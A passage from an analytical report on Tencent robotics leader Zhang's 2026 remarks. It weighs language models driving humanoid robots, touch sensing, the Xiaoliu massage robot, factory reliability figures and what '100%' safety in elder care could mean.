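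Tencent's own results also make the division between cerebrum and cerebellum less clear. RxBrain was supposed to be the cerebrum, but its team added a branch that outputs movements directly, so that one model both planned and acted. In 100 trials on each of three household jobs, it succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 82% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a leading VLA. The comparison is not quite even, because Tencent's model also trained on descriptions and pictures of the intermediate steps.

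A system can also work without a middle layer. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *HomeBody* a common humanoid design with a vision-language model at the top, a VLA below it and a fast body controller at the bottom. They removed the VLA and let OpenAI's GPT Astra choose from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place or opening a drawer. In a kitchen the system had not seen before, a real Unitree G1 tidied up and fetched medicine that was out of view at the start. A split between slow planning and fast control will probably last, as Zhang expects. The particular layers Tencent sells are less likely to last, because a general model may be able to do the work of more than one.

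### Language models given a body

The strongest test of the vat claim came four months after the talk. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave leading language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks were mostly modelled on household and light industrial work. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. It could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice.

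OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, against 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra was perfect at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor. Every model reached its goal on foot in every navigation attempt. The models did far worse at putting things away. Across 90 attempts, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine.

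These results count against the bolder half of Zhang's argument. Astra practised, wrote down what went wrong and did better in a new room, acting on feedback well enough to finish most of its attempts. Whatever a language model lacks at the start, it can gain a good deal from being connected to a body, without Tencent's kind of specialised training.

The results do not refute the claim that language alone is insufficient. Astra also works with images, and the test gave it a camera and hands, similar to what Zhang says intelligence needs. The failures with dishes and laundry also fit his point about understanding what can be done with an object. The test also took place in a simulator, where dropping a plate has no real consequences.

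华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reported that in another simulated contest, four general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and at understanding space, one of the weaknesses Zhang had named. All four lost to a specialised model, Paimon, at complex handling such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it properly after a hint about the handles. When the researchers removed feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. Zhang was right that feedback matters, but general models can use it when they get it.

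Thirty-three minutes is also very slow. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, lists delays between commands and lower reliability among the remaining limits of language models that control robots, but suggests that both can probably be overcome.

Zhang could not have known most of this. OpenAI released the first GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, almost seven weeks after he spoke, and its skill with robots came as a surprise. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a photograph, with striking results after five tries. The vat described most AI reasonably well in July, but by November it no longer described the best models when they had a robot to control.

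For Tencent, the commercial question is whether robot makers will still want specialised models. According to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), most people at IROS, a large robotics conference, expected general and embodied models to divide the work. But the article also described growing pressure on Chinese companies that had bet on specialised models. Tencent's offer is most exposed to that pressure in perception and planning, where general models are already strong.

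### Shared wording in the press

Yicai and 羊城晚报 printed the vat passage in almost the same words, including the list of things AI does well and the order of its failings. This suggests a shared press text, probably Tencent's, so the two reports are better treated as one source for the passage, and its polished wording may differ from what Zhang said aloud. 羊城晚报 reported that he said it on the forum stage, while Yicai included it among his remarks to reporters without saying where he said it.

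Wei didn't mention the vat and instead asked how far robots were from useful factory work, and Zhang responded with his views on VLAs and layers. The article also listed two new models, while Tencent listed three. It left out the VLA, whose technical report was already a month old, so two is probably the better count of what was new that day.

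## The 2026 interviews: safety, touch and where robots can work

After touring the exhibition halls at WAIC 2026, Zhang told reporters that the robots were too much alike. Companies had built similar bodies and found similar jobs for them, as Yicai reported on 19 July. He thought this was because the field was young. Nobody had yet deployed such robots on a large scale, so makers were all looking for uses and tended to find the same ones. Most of the attention went to factories, and Zhang wanted more companies to work on elder care as well.

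He also said elder care is difficult because handling objects and physical contact with people are the hardest things for a robot. In a factory, a robot can usually grip a little too hard or too softly without doing damage, unless the object is fragile, like glass. There is no such margin with people, and he gave the example of a robot crushing an old person's bones while supporting them. He said robots' safety has to be "100%" assured before they enter homes.

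He was much more relaxed about factories. According to 韦 in the Beijing News, Zhang said that AI for the physical world can be used before it is perfect. Some industrial jobs involve few kinds of object and orderly surroundings, so a model already trained on a wide range of recordings needs only some extra data for the job. Tencent had an interest in this view, since it was publicising its own factory trial that week.

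### One millisecond and thirty

Zhang argues for touch on the grounds that it is faster than vision. He told Yicai that touch feedback takes about 1 millisecond and visual feedback perhaps 30, while 韦 quotes him saying that vision takes 15 milliseconds at the fastest. The two figures for vision are compatible, since a camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, and a camera that takes 60 delivers one every 17.

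Suppose a robot's hand moves towards a person's arm at 0.5 metres a second. It travels 0.5 millimetres in 1 millisecond, 15 millimetres in 30 milliseconds, and 50 millimetres in the 100 milliseconds that Zhang says a VLA takes to make one decision.

These distances matter most once the hand has made contact. If flesh resists with 10 newtons for every millimetre of compression, the first half-millimetre adds 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, and 15 millimetres adds 150 newtons, about the weight of 15 kilograms. A real arm would travel further because it also needs time to brake. A camera can help by detecting the person early, so that the hand slows down before contact. But it does not measure how hard the fingers press, and the hand often blocks its view of the point of contact.

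Fast sensing is already available. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, an exhibitor told China Central Television that a new chip the size of a mung bean can complete the loop from sensing to computing to control up to 400,000 times a second. That is far faster than any arm can move. Another exhibitor had made touch sensors about 30% smaller, so that they fit on the curved parts of a hand. Qianjue, a touch-sensor company, announced 100 million yuan in new funding three days before WAIC opened, according to LeiTech.

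In Zhang's view, it is still difficult to combine a large model with signals that arrive at such different rates. A model that decides ten times a second cannot respond separately to each of a thousand touch readings. One solution is for the model to choose the action and the maximum force, while a small, fast controller in the hand loosens the grip whenever the force exceeds that limit. A robot at the Beijing conference picked up a block of tofu while a control chip inside its hand did the computing. Zhang said that much work remained before robots could handle contact with people in this way.

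### Xiaoliu, the massage robot

Tencent showed its own attempt at safe contact in Shanghai, a robot called Xiaoliu, or "Little Six". It succeeds the elder-care robot Xiaowu and made its first public appearance on 17 July, according to IT之家's *腾讯 Robotics X 实验室新一代示范性机器人“小六”首次公开亮相，系“小五”迭代之作* (2026). Tencent calls it a demonstration robot and at that point had not released its specifications or any commercial plans.

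Xiaoliu is a massage robot that moves its joints with cables, somewhat as tendons move fingers. Cables let designers put heavy motors away from the moving parts, which makes the arm lighter and less harmful if it bumps into someone. To teach the robot, Tencent recorded massage technique with a system that captures force, touch and vision together, 羊城晚报 reported. The robot then improved through reinforcement learning, trying movements, receiving a score and adjusting. Tencent wanted it to reproduce both the path of the hands and their pressure.

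Humanoid.Guide's catalogue entry *Xiao Liu* gives more detail but is labelled "Not Verified". It describes a wheeled base and three-fingered hands that tap the back, press points on the shoulders and knead the arms. The robot reportedly keeps its contact force within about 0.2 newtons and adjusts when the person moves. With flesh as stiff as in the example above, 0.2 newtons corresponds to 0.02 millimetres of compression, so the figure is plausible only if the robot's arm yields a little. The entry also lists a price of $90,000 while stating that Tencent has not announced one, so its other numbers may also be unreliable.

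Massage is a sensible place to start because the person sits or lies still and the robot does not carry their weight, but care homes have a greater need for lifting. Tencent's *How Robots Are Helping to Care for the Elderly and Disabled* (2024) describes a Beijing care centre where more than 60% of the 100-plus elderly residents needed help with basic movements. Getting one person up sometimes took four staff, and both residents and carers risked injury. Tencent had shown Xiaowu lifting an old person out of bed in an experimental setting, but the catalogue lists Xiaoliu's strength as 10 kilograms, far too little to lift a person.

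Zhang told Yicai that elder care was among the hardest settings Tencent wanted to explore, and that the company planned to put Xiaoliu in places such as care homes to improve the robot further. Yicai's report does not name a care home or give a date.

Some robots already work in physical contact with frail people. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Intelligent robots aid elderly rehabilitation in Shanghai* (2026) describes a stroke patient in his sixties who trained at a rehabilitation centre with a robotic exoskeleton for standing and walking and another robot for his arm. After two months of treatment, he could eat on his own and walk with a frame. These robots repeat a limited set of exercises in a place built for treatment, which is much easier to make safe than a home.

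Robots can also fail in care homes for reasons unrelated to safety. 于 and 肖 (2025) describe five robots called A Tie that a Hangzhou welfare centre acquired in 2016 to remind residents about medicine and make rounds. The robots understood only standard Mandarin and fitted badly into the staff's routine, and after 2018 the centre kept them mainly for entertainment. Xiaowu also had trouble with dialects, so Xiaoliu's trials will need to test how well it understands them as well as how well its hands work.

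### Four kinds of data

Zhang told Yicai that robots learn from four kinds of data, and that developers need to combine them. Each kind provides something the others lack.

| Data | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internet video | An enormous range of objects, places and actions | Forces, exact hand movements and often a clear view of the hands |
| First-person video of people at work | A view close to that of a robot's head camera | Forces, and movements that a robot's hand can copy directly |
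| Recordings from gloves with sensors | Finger movements and the pressure of contact | Scale, since people have to wear the equipment, and a robot's own body |
| Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot | The robot's own sensor readings and movements | Scale and variety, since it is slow, expensive and tied to one type of robot |

韦 describes the same four kinds of data as a pyramid, with internet video at the bottom and teleoperation at the top. The third layer is UMI, a method in which people record tasks with hand-held grippers. Zhang expected models to need less teleoperation data and more data from the two middle layers as they get better at handling new situations. He added that data quality always comes first.

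The two most plentiful kinds of data contain no direct record of touch, which Zhang considers hardest. Gloves can record it, and an exhibitor in Beijing also showed insoles that record pressure under the feet. But almost all such recordings would show contact that went well. Developers can let a robot break cups while it learns to grip them, but they can't let it hurt old people while it learns to support them, so they have to use dummies, simulations or healthy volunteers. None of these behaves quite like a frail person who suddenly loses balance.

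### How good the factory robots are

The best evidence for Zhang's claim about factories comes from other speakers. At a round table at Tencent's forum, Liu Min, who runs Bosch's robotics business in China, said a factory will pay for a robot only if it completes its task in 6 seconds and gets it right more than 99% of the time. Commercial settings outside the factory can accept about 30 seconds, Liu said, but accuracy there still had to rise above 90%.

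Yao Maoqing of AgiBot reported the strongest result. After three or four months of running on a production line in Nanchang, the company's robots handled more than 60,000 parts in six days with a 99.99% success rate. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, eight robots loaded, unloaded and moved parts on a tablet computer production line from 23 to 28 June.

That accuracy is far above Bosch's threshold, but the speed is less impressive. The whole line averaged one part every 8.6 seconds, based on 60,000 parts in six full days. If the eight robots shared the parts equally, each took about 69 seconds per part. Other machines on the line may have set the pace, but neither figure shows that the robots can meet a 6-second cycle. Yao also said that humanoids in manufacturing were still at the stage of experiments and working alongside other equipment.

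Xiaomi's robot had a harder job, fitting nuts in the company's car factory. According to Li, its success rate when working on both sides at once rose from 90.2% to 98% over four months, compared with 99% for skilled workers. Xiaomi's video showed the robot at triple speed. The company acknowledged that when the robot folds the second side of a parts crate, it has to turn the crate an extra time to line up the catch, which skilled workers can usually find by feel.

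Tencent's own trial took place at a cosmetics factory in Shanghai, where Yuejiang's robots assembled droppers and bottles using Tencent's VLA. Wenhui Bao, a Shanghai newspaper, reported a success rate of over 95% but did not give the number of attempts or how long each took.

Over 60,000 actions, these percentages would produce very different numbers of failures.

| Result or threshold | Success rate | Failures in 60,000 actions |
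|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi at the start | 90.2% | 5,880 |
| Tencent and Yuejiang | over 95% | under 3,000 |
| Xiaomi after four months | 98% | 1,200 |
| Bosch's minimum | 99% | 600 |
| AgiBot in Nanchang | 99.99% | 6 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the companies, but the results mostly support Zhang. Companies are finding uses for robots that make mistakes, because a worker can pick up a dropped part. His suggestion that a new factory job needs only some more data looks optimistic, given that AgiBot and Xiaomi each spent months on theirs. Hardware is another obstacle. Yao said many robot hands need repairs after a week or two of collecting data, or have to cool down after every half-hour of work.

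Homes are also harder for robots than factories. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August that robot models can reach nearly 100% success in a fixed setting after enough training, but that success falls sharply when the objects or surroundings change (吴, 路 and colleagues, *2026世界机器人大会 专题*, 2026). Homes differ from one another far more than workstations do.

### What "100%" could mean

If robots in a care home physically helped each of 100 residents 20 times a day, there would be 60,000 contacts in 30 days. At Bosch's 99%, 600 of them would go wrong, or 20 a day, compared with six over the 30 days at AgiBot's 99.99%.

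Most failures, such as a hand missing a shoulder, would be harmless. If one failure in a hundred caused an injury, the 99% robots would injure six people a month, and the 99.99% robots about one person every 17 months. The 99.99% robots might compare well with human carers, who also have accidents, but they would still fall short of what Zhang asked for.

Testing cannot establish "100%" either. Even if the robots made all 60,000 contacts without an injury, statisticians could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true injury rate was below about one in 20,000 contacts, or about three injuries a month in this care home.

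Safety standards allow some risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines basic terms for the writers of international standards, describes safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, applies the same idea. The maker identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and reduces the risk, first through the design, then through protective devices and finally through instructions. The maker then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

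Robots that balance on legs are also harder to stop safely. Cutting the power stops an ordinary robot arm, but a humanoid without power may fall on the person beside it. In 2025, standards committees were still working on ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots of this kind. The elder-care standard that 于 and 肖 describe, IEC 63310, sets criteria for how well robots perform in connected homes, not for whether they are safe to touch people.

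A literal 100% requirement would keep every robot out of the home. Zhang probably meant something closer to an engineering rule, because he told 韦 and other reporters that the assurance must come from the robot's form as well as its intelligence. For example, a robot's hand can be made too weak to break a bone, whatever commands the model sends. That kind of limit may work well for massage but much less well for lifting, since a robot strong enough to move an adult from bed to wheelchair is also strong enough to injure one. This conflict is a better reason than the percentages to expect elder care to come late, and it means his 2025 forecast of a humanoid in every household depends on much more than falling costs.

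### Two versions of Zhang

Yicai built its article around elder care. Its headline says that the work is not easy and that contact with people allows no errors, and the summary beneath it mentions the crushed bones. Sina and Eastmoney republished the article under essentially the same headline that day, so this was probably the version most readers saw. The article leaves out Zhang's remark that imperfect robots can already work in factories.

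Wei's article, published two days later, is about the gap between demonstrations and production lines. Zhang is one of several sources, alongside Bosch, AgiBot, Yuejiang and a researcher from Peking University. The bones appear there too, but as part of an argument for fast reflexes beneath a slower model. The article leaves out his complaint about sameness and his wish for more companies in elder care. Zhang comes across as fairly optimistic in the Beijing News and worried in Yicai, because he was optimistic about some places and worried about others.

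The factory remark may also have been a company message. On 18 July, Wenhui Bao published an admiring article on the cosmetics trial that made nearly the same point in its own words, without attributing it to Zhang.

None of these reports quotes Zhang on regulation, liability or the wider risks of AI, although the conference gave him an opportunity to discuss them. On 17 July, a forum there began drafting international guidelines for robots in industry, which will cover functional safety and ethics, according to China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). Liability matters to Tencent's plans because its model could choose a movement that another company's robot arm carries out. If that movement injured a resident, the family would want to know which company was responsible.
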